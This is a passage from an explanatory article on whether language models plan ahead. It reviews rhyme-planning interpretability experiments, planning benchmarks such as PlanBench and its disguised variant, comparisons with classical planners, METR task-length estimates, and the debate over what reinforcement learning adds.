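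*Where's the Plan?* suggests why such studies disagree. In larger models, a simple readout at the line break can often predict the coming rhyme. To test whether the models use this information, the researchers replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the other rhyme, and it did so at most 63% of the time. The other models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, hardly ever switched. They drew on the rhyming word in the first line while generating the second.

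Looking back in this way doesn't require a plan. A writer can remember that a line must rhyme with "fright" and think of "night" only on reaching the end. Steering at the rhyming word is therefore weaker evidence of planning than steering at the line break. Steering at the rhyming word worked in all the models Maar and colleagues tested, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Their test with the first line removed is more convincing, because it measures whether the words led towards the rhyme.

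Size clearly helps, but there is no simple threshold: a 27-billion-parameter model kept its plan at the line break, while a 70-billion-parameter one didn't. The small models in these studies also differ from those of 2020. Qwen-3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, about 120 times as many as GPT-3, so finding planning in a small recent model doesn't show that small models planned in 2020.

In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) trained a model with an older design, similar to GPT-2, so that errors on later tokens couldn't influence the computation at earlier positions. It did only slightly worse than a model trained the ordinary way, which suggests that a model of that size does little computation purely to help predict later tokens. The difference grew in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen offer a plausible explanation, that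 planning is hard to learn and models learn it only after exhausting easier ways to lower the loss.

### From stacking blocks to plans of several hundred steps

Benchmarks measure a different ability, because the model must write out a whole plan, which a program then checks. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced the tests that became PlanBench. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, a hand picks up and stacks blocks until they match a required arrangement. The best language model in their first tests solved about 5% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved about a third in 2023.

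The researchers also created Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but replaces words such as "pick up" with unrelated ones such as "attack". The new names don't affect a classical planner, a program that searches through the formal rules. GPT-4 solved almost none of the renamed problems, so its success on the ordinary version probably relied on text about blocks that it had seen in training.

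In September 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of a harder set that required 20 to 40 steps. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, which didn't have this training, had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but less than 5% of the disguised ones. More scale and data had thus helped considerably on the ordinary problems, while the larger gain from reasoning came on the disguised ones, where the wording gave no help. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1-preview to separate the effect of its reward from that of its data.

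Later models do much better still. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between tasks. The paper's method translates each problem into PDDL, a formal language that classical planners can read. This raised GPT-5-mini to 91.6% but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 did far worse alone than with the translation, which brought it to 100% on three of the four tasks. Even recent models therefore vary a good deal in how reliably they plan on their own.

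*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares language models with Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. On standard tasks from eight areas of that competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Scorpion Maidu, and GPT-5 was competitive. Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred steps. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan, at least when they can write as much as they need.

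Augusto Corrêa and colleagues reported in November 2025 that disguising the names in the tasks still lowered the scores of every language model they tested, though less than in earlier studies. A classical planner also uses far less computation than a language model, and its plans follow the formal rules by construction.

### Tasks that take people hours

Planning puzzles come with all their rules specified, which is rare in ordinary work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do tasks, mainly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an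 early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said they weren't robust.

These times measure how long a person needs, not how far ahead the model plans. A task that takes a programmer 16 hours may consist of hundreds of short cycles of changing the code, running it and reading the error message, and a model that recovers well from mistakes can complete it with little planning. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work people rely on. Size, data, rewards and tools all improved between these models, so the trend provides little evidence about which of them was responsible.

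### Did later training add planning or bring it out?

Some of this evidence supports the view that outcome-based training supplied what next-token prediction lacked. R1-Zero improved greatly on the base model whose weights it started from, and o1-preview solved disguised problems that larger models without such training could not. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest a mechanism that would help explain this, although they didn't test it. They propose that a model is under more pressure to plan when it has to continue from its own bad outputs, which it never does under teacher forcing.

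Others think that pre-training had already supplied the ability and that rewards only brought it out. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after training with outcome rewards. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models caught up and often solved more when given hundreds. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages in its pre-training data included answers written by other companies' models, so R1-Zero may have been trained on a good deal of reasoning before it received any reward.

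Long tasks make this hard to settle. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.7. It completes a 15-step task about once in 210 attempts, so eight attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the probability to 0.95, it succeeds 46% of the time. In a test with eight attempts, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, though it could already do every step. Men and colleagues make this point about their own results. They don't think reinforcement learning raised the limit of what their models could do, even where success rose from almost nothing.

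The two views are closer than they seem. The crafting experiments support the second, because rewards worked only where the model already had a usable method. But a plan that a model finds once in 210 attempts is of little use, so getting the model to find it reliably is a real improvement.

A third group holds that present systems still don't plan reliably, and this claim is well supported. Scores still fall when names change, similar models differ widely on the same tasks, and Men and colleagues cite several new benchmarks of long computer-based tasks on which current models still struggle. When Valmeekam's group gave o1 Blocksworld problems that had no solution, it labelled only 27% of them unsolvable and often returned an impossible plan instead. The stronger claim, that these systems merely repeat familiar plans, no longer fits the results on disguised tasks or the plans of several hundred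 steps.
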